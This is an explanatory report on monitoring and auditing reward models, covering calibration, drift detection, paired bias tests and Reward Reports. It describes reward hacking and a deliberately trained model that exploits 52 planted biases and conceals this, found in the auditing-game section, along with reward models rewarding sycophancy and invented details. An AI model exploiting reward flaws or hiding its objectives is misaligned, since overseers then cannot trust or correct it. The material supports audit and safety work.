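A scorer that outputs probabilities is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives 80 per cent, about 80 per cent turn out as predicted. If a lender accepts 100 borrowers with an average predicted default rate of 5 per cent, about 5 should default. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between the predicted and actual rates across the bins, with more weight on bins with more predictions.

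An owner can check calibration to learn whether to trust a high score. Most reward models are poorly calibrated because they have learned only to rank answers to the same prompt. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) converted a popular reward model's scores directly into probabilities, and the model predicted a 0.90 rate of correct answers where the true rate was 0.47.

The owner also needs to check how often correct answers score higher than wrong ones, because even a perfectly calibrated scorer may be unable to tell them apart. For example, if half of all answers are correct, a scorer that gives every answer a 50 per cent chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated.

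Agnihotri and Kapoor are also among the first to follow the gap between reward and truth through a training run. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,584 maths problems. At each of 100 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers per run. The reward for each answer was a much larger model's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. Separate software checked every answer against the answer key and logged the result, which was not used in training.

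Researchers at FuturixAI compared two ways of getting a probability from the same type of 27-billion-parameter model. One was a trained output layer that the company developed. The other, a softmax judge, uses the probabilities that the model gives to the words or letters for "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers calibrated both on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then left them unchanged.

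| Measured on the trained model's own answers | FuturixAI's scorer | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Top score went to the correct answer when only one of eight was correct | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Both scorers gave slightly too little credit on average. FuturixAI's gap stayed nearly flat for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the language model had learned to exploit the scorer. Training with FuturixAI's scorer raised the language model's accuracy on a separate test from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, about the same as training on the answer key (76.9). With the softmax judge, accuracy reached 75.5 per cent. The difference between the two scorers' results could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that a smaller gap produces a better model.

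The results were less favourable in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained the model for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. FuturixAI's scorer gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while true accuracy was 0.17. The same scorer that had previously underestimated accuracy now overestimated it by 0.11. It had been calibrated on answers of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not carry over to a set in which 83 per cent of answers were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

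The scorer accepted 9 to 10 per cent of wrong answers throughout the second run, so the model did not seem to be getting better at fooling it. An alarm should therefore track whether the gap between the scorer's verdicts and the correct ones widens as training continues. A widening gap suggests exploitation, and the developer should stop and look at the answers. If the gap is steady, the likelier problem is poor calibration, which a few labels can fix.

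The evidence comes from one run per setting, all on maths, by a company testing its own product. A hundred steps may be too few for exploitation to appear. Still, logging whether answers are correct without training on that information is a good design that other developers could copy wherever they have an answer key. Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so people have to supply the labels.

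### What fresh labels cost

To check a reward model against people, the owner draws a random sample of prompts and has the current model write two answers to each. People choose the better answer without seeing the scores, and the owner counts how often the reward model scored that answer higher. Banks compare scores with later repayments, which they call outcomes analysis. Exam boards often use weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for matches expected by chance.

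Suppose agreement was 80 per cent at launch and the owner wants to know if it falls to 75. The usual standard is 5 per cent significance, meaning a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For two samples of equal size, each must contain

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090,

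or about 1,100 labelled comparisons per period. The number grows steeply for smaller changes:

| Fall in agreement | Comparisons needed per period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

If three people judge each comparison and each judgement takes five minutes, 1,100 comparisons take 275 hours. Tracking ten languages separately would take ten times as much work. A very large sample at launch roughly halves the number of comparisons needed in later periods, but the launch sample becomes less relevant as the types of prompt change.

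This is affordable for a large AI company, but it only detects large faults. To find a small one like the flattery bonus in the first section, the owner can oversample cases where it is likely, such as answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Those cases then need less weight in any estimate of overall agreement.

Agreement also has two deeper limits. The labels reflect the annotators' tastes, so annotators who like flattery will agree with a reward model that favors it. A more accurate reward model also does not always train a better language model. Liu and colleagues cite work in which moderately accurate reward models did better than more accurate ones, and in which equally accurate ones produced very different results. It is therefore worth using some of the labels to compare the trained model's new answers with its old ones, which tests the outcome of training directly.

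### Repeated tests and false alarms

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the owner runs an independent test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, even if nothing changes. With weekly tests it is 93 per cent. Checking many topics or languages at once also raises the chance of a false alarm.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm among the tests. With 12 tests a year, each gets about 0.4 per cent, and the number of comparisons needed per period rises from about 1,100 to 1,900. Another remedy is to use bounds wide enough to hold at every check at once, so the owner can check as often as they like.

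Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such bounds with a way to get more out of each human label. A second AI model labels many cases, people label a few, and the overlap corrects the AI model's mistakes:

estimated error rate = AI-labelled rate on the large sample + (human-labelled rate − AI-labelled rate on the small sample).

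Suppose the AI labeller finds that a reward model chose the wrong answer in 15 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. People check another 100 and find 22 errors where the AI labeller finds 14. The labeller's error rate for this sample is 8 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 15 + (22 − 14) = 23 per cent. If people label a random sample and judge correctly, the estimate is right on average however poor the AI labeller is, which is a major advantage over trusting a second scorer alone. The labeller has to be good to make the estimate much less noisy.

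The monitor raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of the average error rate since launch exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The method guarantees a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which was a lenient 25 per cent in most of the experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on a small question-answering model, using 1 human-labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. Better AI labellers led to earlier alarms. In the version that adjusted its reliance on AI labels as it ran, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeller and 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In an image-recognition test, the error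 rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and human labels alone at about 800, while a method without any human labels never raised one.

The saving over human labels alone was modest, at 30 steps out of a delay of 250. In principle it can be larger. If ρ is the correlation between human and AI verdicts on whether the scorer erred, the formula for the best use of AI labels implies that the number of human labels needed is multiplied by

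1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of AI labels. With 15 AI labels for each human one and a correlation of 0.7, the 1,100 comparisons in the earlier example fall to about 600. With a correlation of 0.3, they fall only to about 1,000. Guaranteed bounds need more data than this simple calculation allows for.

Averaging since launch also makes the monitor slow to detect late faults. In the question-answering test, harder questions began arriving at step 200, and the average passed the limit 80 steps later. If the error rate had jumped by the same amount at step 2,000, the average would not have passed the limit until about step 2,800. An owner should therefore restart the average with each new version of the scorer or the trained model. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on a reward model, where a whole training run might end before enough human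 labels came in. For internal use, the obvious time to apply the method is between training and release, while a bad result can still stop the launch.

### Effects on users

Labels record what a person thinks of an answer after a few minutes, so they do not show whether the advice worked or whether someone came to rely too much on a chatbot. To find out, a company has to follow users over time through complaints, surveys, usage data and studies of what people did next. These signals are the slowest and most expensive to collect, but they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as they did with the GPT-4o update.

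User complaints and ratings are hard to interpret. A model update usually includes many changes, so a rise in complaints does not show that a particular reward signal is at fault. Thumbs-up ratings are weak evidence when the company also trains on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A fairer test is to keep some users on the older model for a while and compare the two groups on outcomes that were not used in training.

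User feedback is biased. A participant quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said that pop-up surveys are likely to get answers only from unhappy people. Some users never report problems because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. Reading conversation logs avoids some of this bias but intrudes on privacy, and a log may not show what the user was trying to do.

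### NIST's account of the field

The NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, covers the monitoring of AI systems in general but focuses mainly on generative ones. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply these categories to a reward model.

| Category | Question in the NIST report | Example for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reward-truth gap on current answers |
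| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of answers that received no score because of a software error |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether users can tell flattery from sound advice |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Answers containing text that manipulates a grader |
| Compliance | Does it follow relevant rules? | Whether training on user ratings respects privacy law |
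| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Growing reliance on a chatbot among millions of users |

Most of the measures in this section belong to the functionality category. In that category, Rao and colleagues found that practitioners worried more about how to measure than about what to measure. They lacked high-quality reference labels, agreed baselines and thresholds for action, tools for comparing models, and reliable ways to detect drift. They also found it burdensome to track performance over long periods.

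Other problems affected every category. Monitoring methods had no trusted standards, and companies had little incentive to share information about incidents. Outsiders could not see enough of a model or its data to monitor it properly. Monitoring also cost money, needed scarce experts and had to keep up with rapid releases. Participants disagreed or were unsure about basic matters such as who should monitor a system and how often.

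The report's evidence is mainly expert opinion. NIST staff held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme, working from notes because nobody had recorded the sessions. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. This evidence can show what practitioners worry about, but not how common each problem is or which monitoring methods work.

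The report sets no thresholds and recommends no particular measure, so a company that wants to monitor a reward model has to choose both. It also has to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly.

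## How is a reward model audited, and what have audits found?

Monitoring can show that scores or answers have changed, while an audit examines what a reward model rewards. Auditors can do this before anyone uses the reward model for training. University groups have published many audits of publicly downloadable reward models.

### Paired tests

The basic tool is a pair of answers that differ in one feature. The auditor takes an answer, adds the feature to make a second version, has the reward model score both, and repeats this for many prompts. The average difference in score is the bonus the reward model gives for the feature. In this example, with invented scores, the second version opens by praising the user's question.

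| Prompt | Plain answer | With praise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | +0.2 |
| Average | 1.3 | 1.6 | +0.3 |

The standard error of the average difference is 0.1, so the bonus of 0.3 is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.03). The auditor has to compare scores within pairs because scores for different prompts have no common zero. Treating the two columns as separate groups would give a standard error of 0.7, and the bonus would be indistinguishable from the variation between prompts.

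Measuring a bonus is cheap because it takes no human labels. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1, the auditor needs about 200 pairs to detect a bonus of 0.2 at the significance and power used in the previous section. The flattery bonus in the first section's example was 0.2.

Making sure that only one thing changes is harder, because a language model usually writes the second version and may alter the tone or content as well. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) told the rewriting models to make minimal edits, and used models from three companies so that one model's habits would not produce a false result. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested each feature in both directions. Adding it to the lower-scoring answer had to raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer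 had to lower that answer's score. When they asked GPT-4o to explain a reward model's choices, only 36 per cent of its explanations passed both tests. Poor rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but a plausible explanation of a score clearly needs testing.

The auditor must also decide whether a preference is a fault, since many features that raise the reward make answers better. Wang and colleagues call a feature a bias if versions with the feature get a higher reward on average than versions without it, but a separate judge prefers them in fewer than half of the pairs. Their judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

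### Length, hedging, answer order and agreement

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent and ranked at or near the top of RewardBench 2, the successor to the public test mentioned in the first section. Of these, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of the tests used questions with known answers. This avoids arguments about taste, because a preference is plainly a fault if it makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

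To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model attempt school maths problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one right solution (171 words on average) and one wrong one (184 words), then had the model pad the right one to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would pick the right solution equally often whether or not it was padded. The DeBERTa model picked the right solution no more often than chance at normal length, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models picked the right solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

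To test the effect of hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models gave wrong answers higher scores when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged. Accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the right answer was hedged. Training on such scores would push a language model to sound sure even when it is wrong. All five also favoured options in certain positions in a list, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent.

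The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly. The researchers then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model favored that answer.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
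| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Even the best of them chose the user's wrong suggestion on about a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret because that model agreed with correct suggestions only 60 per cent of the time, although it had answered all of those questions correctly without a suggestion. Some of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so sycophancy does not account for all of the 63 per cent.

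Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the writing of particular language models. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, which correspond to 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in its rankings. If a developer's language model wrote in the favoured style, its rewards would be inflated.

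### Values inherited from the base model

An auditor can score a large fixed set of answers and see which score highest, instead of testing one feature at a time. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The method involves no sampling, so anyone can repeat it exactly.

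Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma models gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama models gave its highest scores to "Freedom".

The 2026 study tested whether this was a general pattern, using ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. It used words that experts had sorted into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring answers included five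 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models themselves gave to these words, even before any instruction training. They also compared the two families by rearranging the formula from the first section:

reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + constant.

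This lets an auditor treat any two language models as the "before" and "after" of training, and calculate the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio is misleading for rare words. A fragment whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a log ratio of 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. When they compared a small Gemma model with a small Llama model this way, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 shared words and fragments, and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried.

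Preference training reduces this difference but may not remove it. When the researchers trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model identically on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama-based and Gemma-based models after that many. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

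There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, so these differences are not errors. They are a concern because no annotator asked for them and a developer may not know about them. It is less clear how much a preference among single words affects the long answers chatbots usually give, although the group's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several words.

### Can an audit find a bias that nobody suspected?

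Researchers had to suspect length, hedging and flattery before they could test for them. An obvious objection to auditing is that it will miss whatever the auditor doesn't think of, and nobody at OpenAI had reason to list goblins. Wang and colleagues tried to get round this by having language models propose the biases. Their method needs only the reward model's scores and works as follows:

1. Several language models answer prompts on a given topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
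2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Nobody tells it that the aim is to find biases, because it might then just list well-known ones.
3. Paired tests measure how much the reward model and the judge like each feature.
4. A language model writes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.
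5. The researchers test the survivors on new prompts and discard any that people would not object to.

They ran this search on Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, with prompts on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate preferences from 7 of the topics, and 10 held up in a final test on unseen prompts. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words, which an auditor would be unlikely to put on a checklist. The search found it by accident. A typo in one sampled answer led it to try spelling mistakes and then repeated words, which the reward model penalised, and then extra spaces, which the model rewarded.

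More worryingly, the search found that the reward model preferred unsourced quotations from officials in answers about plausible but made-up events. The researchers then tested invented details in general and found that they raised the score by an average of 2.52. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size means a 93 per cent chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the invented details in only 16 per cent of pairs.

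He and colleagues trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices, using the two-way tests as feedback. Up to 48 per cent of its explanations passed both tests, compared with 36 per cent of GPT-4o's for the same reward model. The researchers also identified six suspected biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, from just 50 pairs of answers it had scored. It seemed to favour padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, adding loosely related uses, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The last contrasts with the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models. A reward model could penalise "I'm not sure" and reward "80–90% confidence", so an auditor who tested only one phrase might draw the wrong conclusion about uncertainty in general.

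Automated discovery only partly answers the objection. To see what their method would miss, Wang and colleagues added artificial bonuses to a reward model, such as one for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise swamped the bonus, but did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature. An audit that uses answers from early in training would therefore miss a habit that first appears later. People also wrote the list of 20 topics, and the choice of topic can change what an audit finds. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, rewarded lists in answers to how-to questions but not in general.

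The judge is another weak point. A feature counts as a bias only if the judge marks it as undesirable, so the method can't find a fault that the judge shares with the reward model. Human judges are slower and also miss faults, but they may miss different ones.

Some of the biases an audit finds may also never affect a language model trained on the scores. If the model never writes triple spaces, for example, training cannot reinforce them. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model on the Skywork scores, and Fein and colleagues did not test this step either. Both studies show what the reward models favor, which is a reason to check a trained model for the same biases but does not prove that it has them.

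### Looking inside and correcting faults

With the weights, an auditor can look for the part of a reward model that produces a bias. Fein and colleagues took the list of numbers that each reward model computes just before its final score. They averaged it over hedged answers and again over plain ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging. If h is the list of numbers for a new answer and p is that direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is

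new h = h − α (p · h) p,

where α = 1 removes the whole component along p.

The researchers used this to sort faults by how easy they are to fix. The correction reduced the biases for length and against hedging. It also made answer order matter less for three of the five reward models. It did not solve sycophancy, because any cut in agreement with users who were wrong either also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. The researchers expect the same difficulty with writing style, which seems hard to separate from content.

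Even when a fault can be corrected, a correction strength that helps one reward model can harm another. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength correction left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35.

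A finer tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one to find features that respond to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, only one of which had formatting such as headings and bold type. They then identified features that were consistently more active for the formatted version and switched off the top ten. Across six reward models, accuracy on the hard items of RM-Bench, a test of resistance to style, rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. Because the translation is imperfect, passing the activity through the autoencoder in the layers they used moved scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 even with nothing switched off, which could hide a small bias.

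These tools are better at locating a known bias than at finding a new one. *Interpreting Preference Models w Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early attempt, reports low expectations of finding unknown faults this way and uncertainty about whether it works better than reading the answers a reward model scores highly. Wang and colleagues also tried to find unknown faults this way and had little success.

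*BiasReducer* (2026) combines the two approaches. It identifies which surface features a reward model responds to and adjusts only the model's final layer, separately for each new dataset. Across five reward models, it improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

He and colleagues retrained the reward models instead. They took pairs of a better and a worse answer, had GPT-4o add one of the suspected biases to the worse answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one. As a control, they trained it on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks fool a reward model.

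| Reward model | Original | Ordinary extra data | Data aimed at the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71 per cent of the improvement. The targeted data helped further, but the Skywork model's score on the sycophancy items fell slightly overall, from 79.5 to 77.1 per cent.

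Fixing one fault can make another worse. Fein and colleagues warn that correcting a single feature may redirect a bias instead of removing it, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) addresses the same problem. The newer reward models that penalise long answers were probably overcorrected. An auditor should therefore rerun all the tests after any correction.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2 even though it rewarded invented details, penalised hedges and sided with mistaken users in 31 per cent of cases. The ranking was correct by the benchmark's own measure, which is how often a reward model picks the better answer across a fixed set of tasks, but that average is insensitive to many faults. When Fein and colleagues applied their corrections for length, order and hedging together, the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1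 to 69.3 per cent, although the corrections had clearly changed how the models treated hedged answers. The benchmark also doesn't measure the gap between two answers' scores, although the size of that gap affects training.

The benchmark's own data can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns and write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any answer. It ran these on part of the RewardBench 2 data to find which patterns were associated with preferred or rejected answers, then checked those patterns on the rest. In the safety section, every answer with an apologetic refusal had the same label, and the odds of that label were 161 times as high with such a refusal as without one. Length and formatting identified many rejected answers in the section on staying focused, and headings helped predict the label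 in the factual section. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the checks.

A reward model could score well on parts of this benchmark by recognising such patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any does, and their other experiments show that a model does not always use a pattern in its training data. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by 10 had no effect on either classifier they trained. Refusing is also often the right response to a dangerous request, so part of the link between refusals and labels is legitimate.

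### The 52-bias exercise

Published audits of reward models rarely show what the auditors missed, because nobody knows the full list of faults. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting the faults itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and memos describing the biases, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five as well, along with new ones described in a prompt. The researchers also trained it to conceal what it was doing. The auditing teams therefore examined a language model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, and had no reward model to examine.

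Four teams that knew nothing about this had about three days to investigate. To succeed, a team had to identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour and list more than 90 per cent of the biases.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
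| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not found after more than 70 |

The key discovery was the made-up documents, which accounted for about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in a collection, or 0.01 per cent. Team 1 found them through a sparse autoencoder feature that activated when the model read a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour. Team 3 began the model's answers with phrases such as "I should remember not to mention", and the model continued with references to reward models that the team could search for. Team 4 identified less than 15 per cent of the biases.

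Access to the training data seems to have helped most. Team 3 had the weights but only conversed with the model, so the data was its main advantage over team 4. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning, with team 1's sentence as the query, ranked one of the documents 20th. That search does not use the audited model, so team 1's speed is weak evidence that looking inside models helps.

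The exercise probably exaggerates how much training data would help in a real audit. Its documents described the biases in plain words, whereas OpenAI's training data probably contained no document describing a bonus for goblins. There were also only four teams, and they differed in size and skill, so their results don't support precise comparisons. Team 4 failed, but its task was not necessarily impossible, because the model would describe all 52 biases when asked about the right fictional study.

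Later work suggests that an auditor can learn more with slightly more access to the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the model for testing audit methods. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared this copy with the model it was built from, using only the numerical scores that each gives to possible next words. They ran both models on ordinary web text and counted which words the retrained model boosted most often. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic", and pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. On Spanish text, the method found colour words, which matched another bias. However, matching words to biases is easier for someone who already knows what the biases are. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" learns to examine Kotlin code,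 but not that the supposed bias concerns one feature of it.

### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the trained model | Odd habits in its answers | Whether a reward signal caused them |
| The reward model's scores | The bonus for any feature someone or some program proposes | Where the bonus came from, and whether training enlarged it |
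| The reward model's weights | Which internal features carry a bias, and whether a simple correction works | Which labels or instructions taught it |
| Training data | Whether the annotators' choices contain the same pattern | Whether the reward model relies on that pattern |
| Training logs | How each signal scored a habit as it spread, how the signals were weighted, and what text the graders received | Anything the company did not record |

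An outsider could have made most of the findings in this section, including the one about triple spaces, using only the reward model's scores. They would also have needed the training logs to trace the faults described in the second section.

These studies all examined public reward models. For the private reward models behind the leading chatbots, most outside researchers have roughly the same access that team 4 had. A company could let them submit pairs of answers and see the scores without sharing the weights or training data. That would be enough to run the paired tests and automated searches on the reward models that affect the most people.

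## What records and change procedures does a scorer need?

A company can trace a fault or reverse a change only if it has kept the right records, and it has to choose what to keep before it knows what will go wrong. OpenAI traced the goblin habit by looking up how each reward signal had scored answers to the same task. If it had stored only the total reward, it would have learned that answers with goblins scored well, but not which signal had raised their scores.

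### What to record

| Record | Contents | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The scorer's weights, code and base model | Whether a fault arrived with an update |
| Preference data | The comparisons, the annotators' instructions and the filtering rules | Where a bias came from |
| Rubric and prompts | The exact wording, and the version of the grader that read it | Why scores changed without a training run |
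| Permitted inputs | The text the scorer may read, with samples of what it did read | How private reasoning reached a grader |
| Weight | The scorer's share of the total reward at each stage of training | Why a useful signal did harm in combination with others |
| Thresholds and scaling | Cut-offs, and any conversion of the raw scores | Why more or fewer cases pass |
| Trained models | Every model trained on the scores, and every dataset that contains those models' answers | Which products may still have the fault |

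A scorer's version number should cover more than its weights. Liu and colleagues recommend versioning the reward model together with its rubrics, prompts, checking rules, thresholds, scaling and method of combining scores, all of which they count as parts of the reward function. They also recommend logging the criteria that some graders write for themselves before scoring an answer, because these criteria help explain the score.

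A supplier can also change part of a scorer without the owner noticing. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) gives the example of a hedge fund whose trading strategy relies on another company's language model. If the supplier upgrades that model, the strategy's returns can shift even though no component is broken and no alarm goes off. A developer who uses a supplier's model as a grader has the same problem, and should record the exact model version that produced each score.

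The leaks of private reasoning to graders showed that a written rule about inputs is not evidence of what graders received. The owner should therefore also save samples of each grader's actual inputs.

### Reward Reports

Banks list their models in inventories, but an inventory entry need not explain what a scorer is meant to achieve. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a document that does. They argue that model cards, the usual summaries of a model's purpose and test results, describe a system at one moment, while many systems change through retraining and use. The owner of a Reward Report revises it for as long as the system runs. It has six sections:

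1. **System details** gives the organisation responsible, a contact, and the dates between which the reward applies.
2. **Optimisation intent** explains the goal in words and lists the measures that make up the reward. It also lists "oversight metrics", which the owner watches but keeps out of the reward, and known cases in which similar systems exploited their rewards.
3. **Institutional interface** covers who is affected, whether the system can explain its decisions, and how people can contest them.
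4. **Implementation** describes how the developer built the reward, how it weighted the parts, where the data comes from, how often it retrains the system, and which engineering tricks matter more than expected.
5. **Evaluation** reports the tests, how well they predict behaviour in real use, any surprises since release, and the standards the system must meet.
6. **System maintenance** sets a date for the next review, lists events that would bring it forward, and keeps a changelog of each update and the reason for it.

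Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation. They say a review should take place when, for example, a safety measure crosses a set limit or a group of affected people with the power to require an audit demands one.

A Reward Report for GPT-4o would have recorded the weight of the new thumbs signal and how OpenAI chose that weight. Its list of oversight metrics would also have made it easier to notice that nobody was measuring sycophancy. Somebody would still have had to test the new signal in combination with the others. For reward models, the template also lacks a question about which later models were trained on a given version of the reward.

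The main worked example is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from public documents and correspondence with the designers. It includes questions such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. Outside researchers led this work, so it does not show whether a company would keep such a report current while shipping updates. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o and goblin faults contain much of what a changelog would, but the company wrote them after the faults had caused damage.

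### The objective hidden in a fraud model

Some scorers have an objective that nobody has written down. A payment company's fraud model can make two kinds of mistake, approving a fraudulent payment or declining a legitimate one. If p is the probability of fraud, declining is cheaper on average when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of a wrongly declined payment and c_FN the cost of an approved fraud. Suppose a fraud costs $200 and the company prices a wrongful decline at $10. It should then decline any payment with more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If a wrongful decline really costs $50, because some customers leave, the right threshold is 20 per cent, and the company is turning away many customers it should keep.

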